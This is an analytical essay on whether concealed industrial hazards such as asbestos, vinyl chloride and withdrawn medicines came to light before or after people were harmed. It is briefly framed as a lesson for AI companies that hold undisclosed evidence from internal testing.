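# Whether concealed industrial hazards became public before people were hurt or only afterwards

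## What it means for a hidden danger to come out before or after harm

A concealed hazard is a danger for which a company holds evidence that it has not given to the public, to regulators or to the people exposed to it. In the best-known case, asbestos manufacturers held medical evidence for decades while workers went on breathing the dust. The question is whether such evidence comes out before anyone is hurt, while people are falling ill and nobody outside knows why, or only once outsiders can see the victims and name the cause. This matters for artificial intelligence because AI companies see warning signs in their own tests that outsiders do not. Much AI development happens behind closed doors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a company runs a system only in-house and regulators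 cannot find out that it exists or what it can do unless the company chooses to tell them. Even the AI incidents of 2026 that Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) analyse in *Deviant Machines* are only the ones that were disclosed. Some of the harms that people fear from AI are catastrophes, so evidence that comes out only afterwards would be too late to prevent them.

### Four dates, three outcomes

Each case needs four dates.

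- **Evidence**: the company has evidence of the danger.
- **First injury**: the first person is hurt.
- **Recognition**: outsiders connect injuries with the product or process. From this date the harm is visible.
- **Surfacing**: the company's evidence, or equivalent evidence from elsewhere, becomes known outside the company.

The outcome depends on when the evidence surfaced. If it surfaced before the first injury, the outcome is "before injury". If it surfaced after the first injury but before recognition, when an outsider first linked the injuries to the hazard, the outcome is "before visible harm". If it surfaced later, the outcome is "after visible harm". Sometimes the victims' injuries are themselves the evidence, so recognition and surfacing happen on the same day. Those cases also count as "after visible harm", because the danger became known only through the injuries.

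In a hypothetical case, a chemical company's laboratory finds in year 0 that a solvent damages the livers of rats, and the company keeps the result secret. The first worker falls ill in year 3. In year 9 a doctor near one of the plants notices a disease cluster (more cases of an illness in one group than chance would explain) and blames the solvent, but the company denies the link. In year 14 a lawyer for the workers obtains the laboratory's papers. The finding surfaces five years after the doctor recognizes the harm, so the case counts as "after visible harm". The company has concealed the hazard for 14 years. During the first three years nobody was ill, during the next six years workers were ill but no outsider had linked their illness to the solvent, and during the last five years the link was openly disputed.

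Avoidable exposure starts when the company has its evidence and ends when people are no longer exposed to the danger. If the plants change nothing until the papers come out, it lasts 14 years, as long as the concealment. If the doctor's finding leads them to fit proper ventilation in year 9, it lasts nine years, although the concealment still lasts 14. If 1,000 new workers a year handle the solvent and 2 in 100 of them eventually fall ill, nine years of exposure lead to 180 illnesses and 14 years lead to 280. Workers who handled the solvent only before year 0 are not counted, because the company did not yet have any evidence to warn them with.

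Suppose now that exposure stops as soon as the evidence surfaces, and move the surfacing date:

| Evidence surfaces | Outcome | Workers exposed since year 0 | Eventual illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | Before injury | 2,000 | 40 |
| Year 6 | Before visible harm | 6,000 | 120 |
| Year 14 | After visible harm | 14,000 | 280 |

The top row counts forty people who felt well in year 2 but will fall ill anyway, because the solvent works slowly. For slow diseases, then, a danger can become public "before injury" and still be revealed too late to keep some people from falling ill.

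### Fixing the dates in a real case

In real cases, it is rarely clear when a company first had evidence of a hazard, especially if the evidence sat in one chemist's drawer. American product-safety law offers a usable rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a firm as having information once it has reached an official or employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. The Commission also treats the firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by investigating complaints with due care. (The text of the Code's *Imputed knowledge* rule was the same in February 2026.) The firm doesn't have to be certain. The first information about a potential hazard may be enough to start the obligation to report, and the Commission tells firms not to wait for a serious injury or death. The rule covers consumer products and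 not hazards such as factory dust, but it is also a useful way to date evidence in those cases. By this test, a company has the evidence in a memo from the day a competent person read it, even if the memo never reached the board.

*Coping with Insidious Injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988), a sociological study of the American asbestos company Johns-Manville, describes how insurers and asbestos firms went to court over whether an asbestos injury arises when a worker is first exposed or when the disease shows itself. The answer determined whether the company's insurers from the 1930s and 1940s had to pay, or whoever insured it when the patient fell ill. By 1982 four appeals courts had issued conflicting rulings. Dating the injury from its first symptoms is more practical for comparing cases, since nobody can tell which day's dust did the damage. However, it makes the record look slightly better,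 because evidence can count as "before injury" when the harm was already under way in people's lungs.

The date of recognition is the least definite of the four, as asbestos shows. A doctor in England reported the first case of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 1906, and by 1930 British studies strongly suggested that the dust caused lung disease. According to Calhoun and Hiller, the danger became steadily clearer to Johns-Manville's executives from the early 1930s. Specialists had therefore recognised the harm at about the same time as the company, or earlier, while most of the people breathing the dust had not. Conclusive independent research, mainly by Irving Selikoff of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, began to appear only in 1964. In 1977 a lawyer for victims found the executives' letters from the 1930s. The concealment lasted a little over 30 years if it ended with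 Selikoff's research, and about 45 if it ended with the discovery of the letters. Either way, asbestos is classified as a danger that came out after visible harm.

A hidden danger may be disclosed to some people but not others. If a company files a report with a regulator who keeps it confidential, the evidence has left the company, but the people at risk know no more than they did. AI is a current example. California, New York and the European Union have all set up incident reporting for AI, but according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), none of them has created a public register.

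### Concealment, ignorance and honest dispute

Concealment in this sense does not require a plot. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986 after managers at NASA, the American space agency, went ahead with the launch despite warnings from inside. According to the publisher's description on Chicago Reference's page for *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the decision was a disastrous mistake and not misconduct, even though the managers had all the information. PSNet's summary of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) gives part of the explanation, which is that knowledge had scattered into separate silos within the organisation and people inside each silo tended towards secrecy. Whether a warning was suppressed or got lost between departments matters enormously for assigning blame, but it makes no difference to an outsider who needed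 the warning, so both count as concealment if the evidence stayed inside.

A company cannot conceal a hazard that nobody has thought of. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), which draws conclusions from a century of health and environmental warnings, distinguishes such *ignorance* from *risk* and *uncertainty*. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. Under uncertainty, they have no adequate basis for the probabilities. Under ignorance, some of the possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone. The agency's example of ignorance is chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody recognized that they could deplete the ozone layer until scientists proposed a mechanism in 1974.

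The agency also distinguishes ignorance throughout society from what it calls institutional ignorance, where the relevant information exists but the people making the decision do not have it. Institutional ignorance can arise because someone conceals the information, or because it was published in a journal that no official reads.

Cases in which no one looked for the danger fall in between and are hard to classify. Vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, as a new disease of cattle in 1986. The British agriculture ministry's early position relied on the assumption that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Meanwhile, the government reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence, though no one was looking for any. The European Environment Agency calls this a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm"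 for "evidence of no harm". A firm that behaves this way has no file to leak, so a historian looking for concealed documents will miss it. The American due-care rule addresses part of this problem by treating a firm as if it knew what a reasonable inquiry would have found.

In an honest scientific dispute, unlike concealment, both sides can see the data. Companies accused of concealment usually answer that the science was in dispute, and sometimes they are right, because early findings are often weak and a firm may read them differently from its critics in good faith. Johns-Manville's executives argued that the English findings did not apply to American conditions and that the sick workers had "individual susceptibilities". These objections were convenient for the company, but taken alone they are ordinary scientific ones. However, the industry also paid for studies at the Saranac Laboratories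 in New York State under an agreement that let the funders decide whether and in what form to publish the results. They would not have needed that control if they had merely disagreed about the evidence. In 1935 Johns-Manville's general counsel also wrote to the president of another asbestos firm that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity".

The same issue arose in a later asbestos case, in which Georgia-Pacific, an American maker of building materials, claimed legal confidentiality over research related to asbestos lawsuits. In 2013, a New York appeals court found reason to believe that the company had taken part in a fraudulent scheme and ordered it to give the documents to a judge for private inspection (Center for Public Integrity, 2013). The ruling did not establish that fraud had taken place. Still, Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of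 science and law, remarked that nobody should claim legal secrecy for something they also present as good science, and that seems right as a test.

### Evidence that surfaces and changes nothing

A hazard can become public well before anyone acts on it. The solvent example optimistically assumed that exposure stopped as soon as the papers came out. The European Environment Agency found that in many of its cases, adequate information about the hazard existed well before regulators acted decisively. Either nobody brought it to the right officials in time or the officials discounted it. With asbestos, the industrial chemicals known as PCBs and a few others, decision-makers ignored even "loud and late" warnings because of short-term economic and political pressures. Antibiotics in farm animals are perhaps the clearest example, since secrecy played little part. A British expert committee under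 Michael Swann anticipated many of the problems of drug resistance in the 1960s, but researchers did not follow up its concerns until the 1990s.

The European Environment Agency's second volume, from 2013, describes most of the cases in the series as "false negatives", meaning that early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. The agency also set out in that volume to look for the opposite error, regulation that later turned out to be unnecessary. *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, by Le Menestrel and Rode in the same volume, concludes that companies have frequently neglected early signals about their own products, often for economic motives. Because the editors chose these cases for their lessons, the cases cannot show how often warnings fail in general, but they do show that years of concealment and years of inaction should be counted separately.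 If the regulator in the solvent case had needed two more years to act after the papers came out, avoidable exposure would have lasted 16 years, with only 14 of those due to secrecy.

Some of that delay is defensible. Officials facing a new technology must either act on limited evidence, and perhaps regulate unnecessarily, or wait for more while people may get hurt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Concealment makes the dilemma worse because officials have less evidence than the company does.

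### Injuries that stay out of sight

When a boiler explodes, the first injury and the recognition of danger happen in the same second. Evidence about the boiler can therefore come out before anyone is injured or after the harm is visible, but almost never in between, when people have been hurt and outsiders haven't noticed. This middle outcome is possible when injuries are what Calhoun and Hiller call *insidious*, meaning that the link between cause and symptom is obscure. They list four features, any of which can make an injury insidious.

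1. The injury appears only after a long delay.
2. It strikes only some of the people exposed.
3. It takes the form of a higher rate of a disease that also has other causes.
4. The victims are scattered through the population.

Asbestos has all four. Asbestosis generally develops over 10 to 30 years. The related lung cancers mostly appear 20 to 30 years after first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after 20 to 40. By then, a shipyard worker of the 1940s had long since changed jobs or retired. According to estimates presented to Congress in 1978, asbestos diseases would eventually kill 40 percent of the four million most heavily exposed American workers. Even at that rate, the dust would not kill most of them, so explanations based on individual susceptibility seemed plausible.

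When a disease has other causes, the harm done by one substance is hard to see. Suppose 1,000 people worked with a substance that doubles their risk of a common cancer from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. Twenty of them get the cancer, ten because of the substance, and doctors can't tell which ten by examining them. If the twenty live in different towns, each doctor sees a single patient with an unremarkable disease. Only someone with a list of the workers and a normal cancer rate for comparison can notice the excess, and usually the company has the list. Mesothelioma is the exception among the asbestos diseases because it occurs almost exclusively in people exposed to asbestos, so each case points to its cause. But doctors did not recognise it in the medical literature until the 1940s.

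A company can also delay recognition further. Johns-Manville did not tell workers when their medical examinations showed signs of disease, and the outside physician for one of its plants reportedly did not know until 1972 that the plant used asbestos. Calhoun and Hiller conclude that from the mid-1960s, when Selikoff's research came out, no change in the company's ordinary operations could have undone most of the damage for which it faced claims two decades later. Safer practice could only have reduced the number of people who would fall ill years later.

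## How often evidence came out first: the counts that exist

No well-known study has measured what share of concealed hazards became public before anyone was hurt, though someone may have counted it for a single industry. The large collections of cases measure other things. The European Environment Agency's case histories measure how long governments took to act on a warning, and a pair of Oxford studies of withdrawn medicines measure how long a drug was on sale before someone reported that it had harmed a patient. Both include only known hazards, so neither can show how many stayed hidden.

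To measure directly how often evidence came out before people were hurt, researchers would need a list of every hazard, made when each company first had its evidence. They would then track when the evidence for each one became public, if it ever did. Nobody outside the companies can make that list, because the hazards are secret.

### From warning to action

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 case studies of well-known hazards to workers, the public and the environment. Its editors chose only cases where enough was known about the damage to judge how well governments had dealt with it. That condition tends to exclude hazards caught early, since they would have done little damage to assess.

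The editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what losses resulted, and what lessons followed. The authors were experts who had often taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on the ozone layer. Such people know the evidence well, but they may remember the early warnings as clearer than they looked at the time.

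A "first credible warning" differs from a company's first evidence. The European Environment Agency dates the asbestos warning to an 1898 report by Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, who wrote that the dust had already proved injurious. It dates the radiation warning to the first reports of injuries, in 1896. Outsiders gave both warnings because people were already hurt. The 1974 warning about chlorofluorocarbons, however, came about a decade before anyone found the ozone hole.

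The agency doesn't calculate an average delay, but it says that in many of the cases the gap between identifying the problem and acting effectively was "certainly many years or decades", and in some cases more than a century. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, 100 years after Deane's report. Secrecy can explain only part of that delay, since a government inspector had the essential information at the start. The United States acted much faster on chlorofluorocarbons, banning them from aerosols in 1977, three years after the warning.

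For the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the editors chose topics on the advice of several groups, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health that the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff helped to found. Outside experts reviewed the case studies. Consulting such groups is a sensible way to find instructive cases, but specialists in industrial disease will naturally think first of hazards that made people ill.

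The cases also differ in how much anyone concealed. The second volume covers Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning in Japan. Chisso, the chemical company responsible, knew it was discharging methylmercury and obstructed research into the disease. Doctors officially identified the disease in 1956, but Chisso kept using the polluting process until 1968. The same volume covers New England water pipes whose plastic lining leached a solvent called PCE into drinking water. Johns-Manville, the asbestos company, also made such pipes. But scientists had published a good deal about PCE's toxicity before the pipes were installed, and the chapter's summary states that the science was not hidden. Calculating a rate of concealment from these volumes would first require separating cases like Chisso's from cases like the pipes.

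The closest thing to a success rate comes from a chapter near the end of the second volume. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, written by David Gee, counts five precautionary actions among 34 case studies:

- the European ban on hormones in cattle feed
- European rules on genetically modified organisms
- France's 1984 ban on TBT, a chemical in ships' paint
- France's 1999 ban on the pesticide Gaucho
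- "arguably", the European ban on some antibiotics as growth promoters in farm animals

Five out of 34 is 15 percent. Gee counts government action rather than disclosure, and the harm from genetically modified organisms, one of his five, is still contested, so the figure is not the share of hidden dangers that came out in time.

Gee's chapter also describes three hazards on which regulators moved quickly once there were victims: the drug DES, which doctors gave to pregnant women; the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride; and the pesticide DBCP. For each, four to seven cases of a very rare cancer or of damaged sperm production were enough to prompt action. All three count as "after visible harm", but so does asbestos, which had killed people for decades, so the label covers very different outcomes. Even when evidence comes out only after people are hurt, it can come out fairly early if the injury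 is rare and distinctive.

### Alarms that critics called false

The agency's volumes collect warnings that people ignored, while critics of regulation have collected warnings they think people should have ignored. For the 2001 volume, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Some of the people they consulted pointed to an American publication with about 25 examples, but on closer examination would not put forward even the best half dozen.

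Hansen and Tickner therefore looked for examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. The chapter builds on a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and found 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. To decide this, they consulted international scientific reviews first, then national ones, and journal articles where neither existed.

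Only four of the 88 passed: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and the maize disease Southern leaf corn blight. About a third were real risks. For roughly another third, such as mobile phones, the science was unsettled when they wrote. The rest included alarms that no regulator ever acted on, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer.

Hansen and Tickner's count does not fully support their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. They found four false alarms among 88 cases, which is under 5 percent, but the share would be more than a third if all the unsettled cases proved harmless. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by critics, so they are a sample of complaints about regulation, not of precautionary decisions. The count also leaves out public scares that regulators ignored, because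 it covers only regulatory mistakes.

The third that turned out to be real is more interesting for dating disclosures. Some critics had listed acid rain as a scare, for example, but a US federal research programme found that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests. When a warning comes early and the response works, there are few victims to prove the warning right, and years later it can look unnecessary. Some cases that belong under "before injury" may therefore appear in books about needless panic.

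### How long harmful medicines stayed on sale

Medicines are much better documented than industrial chemicals, because regulators license them individually and publish withdrawals. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and textbooks. They found 644 withdrawn products and excluded 182, such as herbal and over-the-counter products and drugs that companies had dropped for purely commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, they recorded when it went on sale, when someone first reported the harmful reaction, and when a country first withdrew it.

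The medians are as follows.

| Interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The medians of separate intervals need not sum to the median of the whole period. For the middle half of products, the first report came 2 to 20 years after launch, and the withdrawal came 1 to 15 years after that report.

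Reports of harm probably did come faster after 1960, since monitoring got better, but the study's design exaggerates the improvement. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the list only if someone reported harm and a country withdrew the drug within about eight years, so the list omits any 2005 drug whose dangers take 20 years to emerge. Countries were no quicker to withdraw a drug after the first report of harm when that report came soon after launch.

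For 330 of the products, or 71 percent (72 in the study's summary), the best evidence behind the withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. That share fell from 85 percent for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35 percent for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the last group includes only 26 products.

In 49 cases, or 11 percent, the decision rested on animal studies. This is the study's closest figure to a count of dangers found before patients were visibly harmed. But people had already been taking these drugs, and some may have fallen ill without anyone linking the illness to the drug. The figure also excludes every drug that failed in animal tests or early trials and never went on sale, and a working system would catch most dangers at those stages.

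The same team's earlier study, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), looked only at deaths. It found 95 medicines for which death was a documented reason for withdrawal, and case reports were the evidence for 83 percent of them. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, 12 in the second year, and 38 (47 percent) later. The delay did not shrink consistently over 60 years. In an extreme case, the first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole dates from 1952, but no country withdrew it until 1974, when Norway and Sweden did.

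Physicians treating the victims made 76 percent of the published reports of deaths. Another 18 percent of deaths came to light through reports to regulators, and clinical trials accounted for only two.

These counts measure when a hazard was detected, not whether it was concealed. Suppose a drug goes on sale in year 0 and a doctor publishes the first report of liver damage in year 8. The manufacturer may have seen the same damage in a trial in year 1 and kept quiet for seven years, or may have learned of it from the doctor. Either way, the data would show a delay of eight years. Researchers would need the manufacturer's files to tell the two cases apart.

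Onakpoya and colleagues mention some concealment in passing. Of eight deaths from dithiazanine iodide, only two appeared in published reports, and the other six were in a pharmaceutical company's brochure. They also cite a manufacturer that paid a large fine for withholding safety data on a drug linked to numerous deaths. Such cases suggest that some of the "first reported" dates are later than the first deaths a company knew about. But Onakpoya and colleagues don't count these cases, so their study can't be used to estimate how common they are.

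### Eight famous concealments

No existing count uses the four dates from the previous section, so the table below applies them to eight well-known cases. The recognition dates for asbestos and smoking, and the 1925 warning about leaded petrol, come from the European Environment Agency. Most of the other dates come from the usual accounts of each case and are approximate. An asterisk marks a row that is hard to code.

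| Case | Evidence | First injury | Recognition | Surfacing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos: dust that scars the lungs | Early 1930s | By 1898 | 1906–1929 | 1964 (independent research), 1977 (company letters) | After visible harm |
| Leaded petrol: lead that damages the brain* | 1922–24 | 1923–24 (workers), unknown (children) | 1924 (workers), 1970s (children) | 1924–25 | After visible harm for workers, before it for children |
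| Tobacco: cigarettes that cause lung cancer | 1953 | Long before 1950 | 1951 | 1994–98 (company papers) | After visible harm |
| PFAS: long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick and stain-proof products* | From 1961 | Unknown | 1998–99 (cattle), 2011–12 (people) | 1998–2001 | Before visible harm, if only people count |
| GM ignition switch: a car switch that could slip, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags | 2001–04 | 2004 | 2007 | 2013–14 | After visible harm |
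| Boeing 737 MAX: software that could force the aircraft's nose down | 2012–16 | October 2018 | November 2018 | November 2018 (software), October 2019 (internal messages) | After visible harm |
| Oil companies' climate research: forecasts of warming from fossil fuels* | 1977–82 | Impossible to date | 2004 | 1979 (public science), 2015 (company papers) | Depends on the definition |
| Opioid marketing: abuse of the painkiller OxyContin* | 1997–99 | Late 1990s | 2000–01 | 2007 | After visible harm |

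Leaded petrol is hard to code because it hurt two groups at different times. Workers who made the lead additive died in 1923 and 1924, and the newspapers found out. Children who breathed exhaust fumes were harmed without anyone noticing, and firm evidence came only in the 1970s. Experts at an American hearing in 1925 had warned about the danger to public health, so the row lists children as "before visible harm". That is generous, because the warning was a prediction. According to the European Environment Agency, virtually no independent research followed for several decades, and most of the information came from industry or researchers it sponsored.

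Company papers on PFAS had reached American regulators by 2001, about ten years before a scientific panel linked one of the chemicals to human diseases. But a farmer in West Virginia had already blamed chemical waste for the deaths of his cattle. If those deaths count as injuries, the PFAS row changes to "after visible harm".

The oil companies' research is the hardest of the eight cases to classify. Their forecasts resembled what university and government scientists were publishing at the time. Under the previous section's definition, a concealment can end when outsiders publish equivalent evidence. On that reading, the danger was public by 1979, perhaps before anyone was hurt, and the public learned in 2015 how much the companies had known. The first injury can't be dated, because nobody can identify the first person harmed by climate change. The 2004 date for recognition refers to the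 first study that linked a particular heatwave to human influence on the climate.

It is hard to say what was hidden about opioids. Doctors had long known that these drugs cause addiction. Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, had evidence that people were abusing the pills while its sales staff told doctors that this drug was less prone to abuse. The row for opioids belongs in the count if the hazard is that false claim, but not if it is the drug itself, since nobody concealed that hazard.

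Even the rows without an asterisk involve choices. The 2007 date for the ignition switch is when a Wisconsin state trooper linked a fatal crash to the switch in a report that hardly anyone read. Someone who thinks one trooper is too few would move recognition to 2013, which wouldn't change the outcome. Asbestos could be split into three rows, which would turn one late disclosure into three. The conclusions of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* give separate dates for each disease: asbestosis between 1906 and 1929, lung cancer in 1955 and mesothelioma in 1960.

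### Why the table cannot give a rate

None of the eight rows is a clear "before injury", but people know these eight names because of the victims. A list of famous scandals consists almost entirely of hazards that became public after visible harm, so it can't show how often evidence comes out before anyone is hurt.

Early disclosures are also hard to include in such a table because outsiders can fill in the "evidence" column only when they have seen the company's files. In most of these cases, they saw the files because courts, prosecutors or accident investigators demanded them after people were hurt. If a firm withholds a test result for three months and then quietly recalls the product, nobody is likely to sue, and no historian will learn when the firm first had the result.

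Hazards that never became public are missing from the counts too. Some of these hurt nobody, because the company redesigned the product without telling anyone why. Others may be making people ill now, while doctors blame something else. Recent decades must contain more of these hazards than the record suggests, since concealment can last decades. The asbestos executives' letters stayed private for more than 40 years, and a company that began hiding something similar in 2000 might not be found out until the 2040s.

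A made-up example shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose a historian collects 40 famous cases of concealment, 2 of which became public before anyone was hurt. Suppose also that another 60 became public before anyone was hurt but have been forgotten, and that 100 hazards have never become public.

| What the historian counts | Before injury | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The famous cases | 2 | 40 | 5% |
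| Famous and forgotten cases | 62 | 100 | 62% |
| Famous and never-exposed cases | 2 | 140 | 1.4% |
| All of them | 62 | 200 | 31% |

The same 40 scandals are consistent with evidence having come out first in 1.4 percent of cases or in 62 percent. Collecting more scandals wouldn't narrow this range, because the cases missing from the count never became scandals.

The effect of forgetting follows a simple formula. If a case with visible victims is *r* times as likely to enter the collection as a case that came out before injury, then

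true odds = *r* × odds in the collection.

The historian's odds of early disclosure are 2 to 38. If victims make a case 20 times as likely to be remembered (*r* = 20), the true odds are 40 to 38, so 51 percent of cases were early disclosures. Even a modest bias can require a large correction. Suppose, for illustration, that Gee's 5 precautionary cases out of 34 were early disclosures. An *r* of only 5 would then raise his share from 15 percent to 46 percent. Nobody has measured *r*, and the formula corrects only for forgotten cases, not for hazards that are still secret.

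The result also depends on how concealment is defined. Every company holds evidence privately for at least a few days, so without some minimum delay every reported hazard would count as concealed. Suppose that in 45 of the 60 forgotten cases the company reported the problem itself within a month, which most people wouldn't call concealment. Removing those 45 lowers the share of cases in which evidence came out first from 62 percent to 31 percent (17 of 55) among hazards that became public, and to 11 percent (17 of 155) when never-exposed hazards are included. A study would need to fix the minimum delay before counting, because choosing it afterwards would let researchers steer the result.

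Better counts would need records that exist whether or not there are victims. Studies of who detects corporate fraud don't qualify, since they begin with frauds that somebody detected. The reports that American companies must send to regulators about dangerous chemicals and consumer products come closer, although they omit whatever a company fails to report. A bankrupt manufacturer's complete archive might be better still. A researcher could list every hazard that its engineers and doctors recorded and trace when each one became public. The resulting rate would apply to only one company, probably a badly run one, but it would count hazards that never led to a lawsuit or a famous scandal.

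## Disease clusters: when the sick revealed the hazard

A disease cluster can expose a hidden hazard even if no one leaks a document, because the illnesses are themselves evidence. People breathe or swallow something harmful at work or near a factory, and years later several of them develop the same illness. Someone who sees more than one of the cases, such as a plant doctor or a union official, suspects a common cause and reports it. Regulators and lawyers then have grounds to ask the company what it knows. Any of these steps can fail. One doctor noticed two clusters among workers exposed to vinyl chloride, the gas used to make the plastic PVC. The first led to no new exposure limit for ten years, while the second led to one within eleven weeks.

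### The cluster that stayed inside the industry

In 1954 the Manufacturing Chemists Association, the American chemical industry's trade body, set a limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) of vinyl chloride in workplace air. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical came to doubt this limit. Sass, Castleman and Wallinga recount in *Vinyl Chloride* (2005) that in 1959 V. K. Rowe of Dow wrote to his counterpart at B.F. Goodrich, a large PVC producer, that 500 ppm would cause "rather appreciable injury" to people who breathed it all week. Rowe asked him to keep this opinion confidential but to use it as he saw fit in Goodrich's plants. Dow published its animal results in 1961 and recommended 50 ppm, but the industry kept the 500 ppm limit.

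In 1964 John Creech, a physician who examined Goodrich workers, found acroosteolysis, a very rare and painful disease that destroys bone in the fingers, in four men from one part of a plant. The link with their work seemed obvious to him. According to the European Environment Agency, Goodrich's medical director asked a doctor at another plant to look for cases "as quietly as possible". At a private meeting in 1966, company doctors learned that 1 percent of PVC workers had the disease, and 6 percent of those who cleaned the vats. Goodrich's researchers wrote up 31 cases the next year. Creech later testified that the first draft he saw named vinyl chloride as the cause, but the final version did not.

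The trade association also paid for a University of Michigan study. In 1969 the researchers recommended enough ventilation to keep vinyl chloride below 50 ppm. The association's health committee voted seven to three against accepting the report as written, and the version that appeared in 1971 gave the cause of the disease as unknown. A Romanian team had published the link between the disease and vinyl chloride in 1963, so the companies could not keep it entirely secret, but few American workers or officials were likely to see the Romanian publication.

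### Liver cancer in rats and in workers

The first evidence of cancer came from research on the bone disease. P. L. Viola, the company doctor at an Italian plant of the Belgian firm Solvay, exposed rats to vinyl chloride and found tumours. He reported them at a cancer congress in Houston in May 1970. But his rats had breathed 30,000 ppm, 60 times the workplace limit, and he cautioned that nobody could draw conclusions about human disease from them. The trade association used that caution in its 1974 *Vinyl chloride chronology*, pointing out that its health committee had considered further research despite it.

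Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, then tested much lower doses. Four European chemical companies helped pay for his experiments, which began in 1971 and eventually used more than 7,000 animals. By late 1972 he had found liver and kidney cancers at 250 ppm, half the legal limit for American workers. That October the Manufacturing Chemists Association told its members, in its *Preliminary Notice of Meeting of the Technical Task Group* (1972), that American and European producers had confirmed an agreement to share research data. The European Environment Agency calls it a secrecy agreement, because the signatories had to keep the Italian results confidential. At a meeting in Washington on 14 November, D. M. Elliott of the British company ICI would not discuss the results until everyone had cleared the tables of note paper.

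By then two men from the PVC section of Goodrich's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of liver angiosarcoma, a cancer of the liver's blood vessels. CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1997), which reprints the American public health agency's report of February 1974, lists four deaths, in January 1968, September 1971, March 1973 and December 1973. Each man had worked with PVC for at least 14 years before he fell ill. Doctors had diagnosed the last two with cirrhosis, and only the autopsies showed the cancer.

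After the December death, Creech, now the plant physician at Louisville, realised that three of the men had worked in the same place and had had the same extremely rare tumour. Goodrich told the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, on 22 January 1974 and told the press the next day. A week later the company reported a fourth case, apparently the man who had died in 1968.

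The discovery was partly luck. Medical World News, in *New materials--and perhaps some old ones--harbor new dangers* (1974), reported that examinations and a search of medical records after the announcement had found three deaths from the same cancer at a Goodyear plant in Niagara Falls. That cluster was as large as the one that alerted Creech, but nobody had reported it. Anthony Mazzocchi, whose union represented the Niagara Falls workers, told the magazine that they needed a doctor who, after seeing two or three men with the same symptoms, would "have the guts to yell about it, out loud". The European Environment Agency believes that Maltoni's results influenced Goodrich's decision to come forward. If so, the companies' private knowledge helped make the deaths public.

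### What regulators knew before the announcement

A year earlier, in January 1973, NIOSH had requested all information about the hazards of vinyl chloride, and according to the European Environment Agency the companies had to comply. By then the American producers had known about the 250 ppm result for two months. Their representatives met NIOSH officials on 17 July 1973. The Manufacturing Chemists Association's *Notes on Meeting between representatives of MCA Technical Task Group* (1973) list Rowe of Dow, who had written the 1959 letter, among the industry's delegates. The covering letter records one participant's impression that, a few days before the meeting, only the British government had heard of the European project.

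Accounts differ on what the delegates disclosed. The Second Circuit's *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), a federal appeals court ruling, implies that NIOSH learned of the 250 ppm finding that day. The European Environment Agency and Sass and colleagues maintain that the delegates left it out, and the agency says they mentioned only Viola's tumours at 30,000 ppm. These two accounts are not independent, since Sass and Castleman worked on both, and both rely on a history of the industry by Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner. The judges had the industry's own chronology. Most likely, the officials heard about animal tumours in Europe but not about liver cancer at half the legal limit.

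Maltoni had presented early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, which technically puts the evidence "before visible harm". But regulators don't seem to have noticed, so "after visible harm" describes the case better. Officials could also have read Dow's 1961 paper, the articles on the bone disease and Viola's results, but none of these had persuaded them to enforce a lower limit. Falk and Carter, who worked at CDC, wrote that scientists widely accepted that vinyl chloride causes cancer only after the Louisville announcement, about three years after Viola published.

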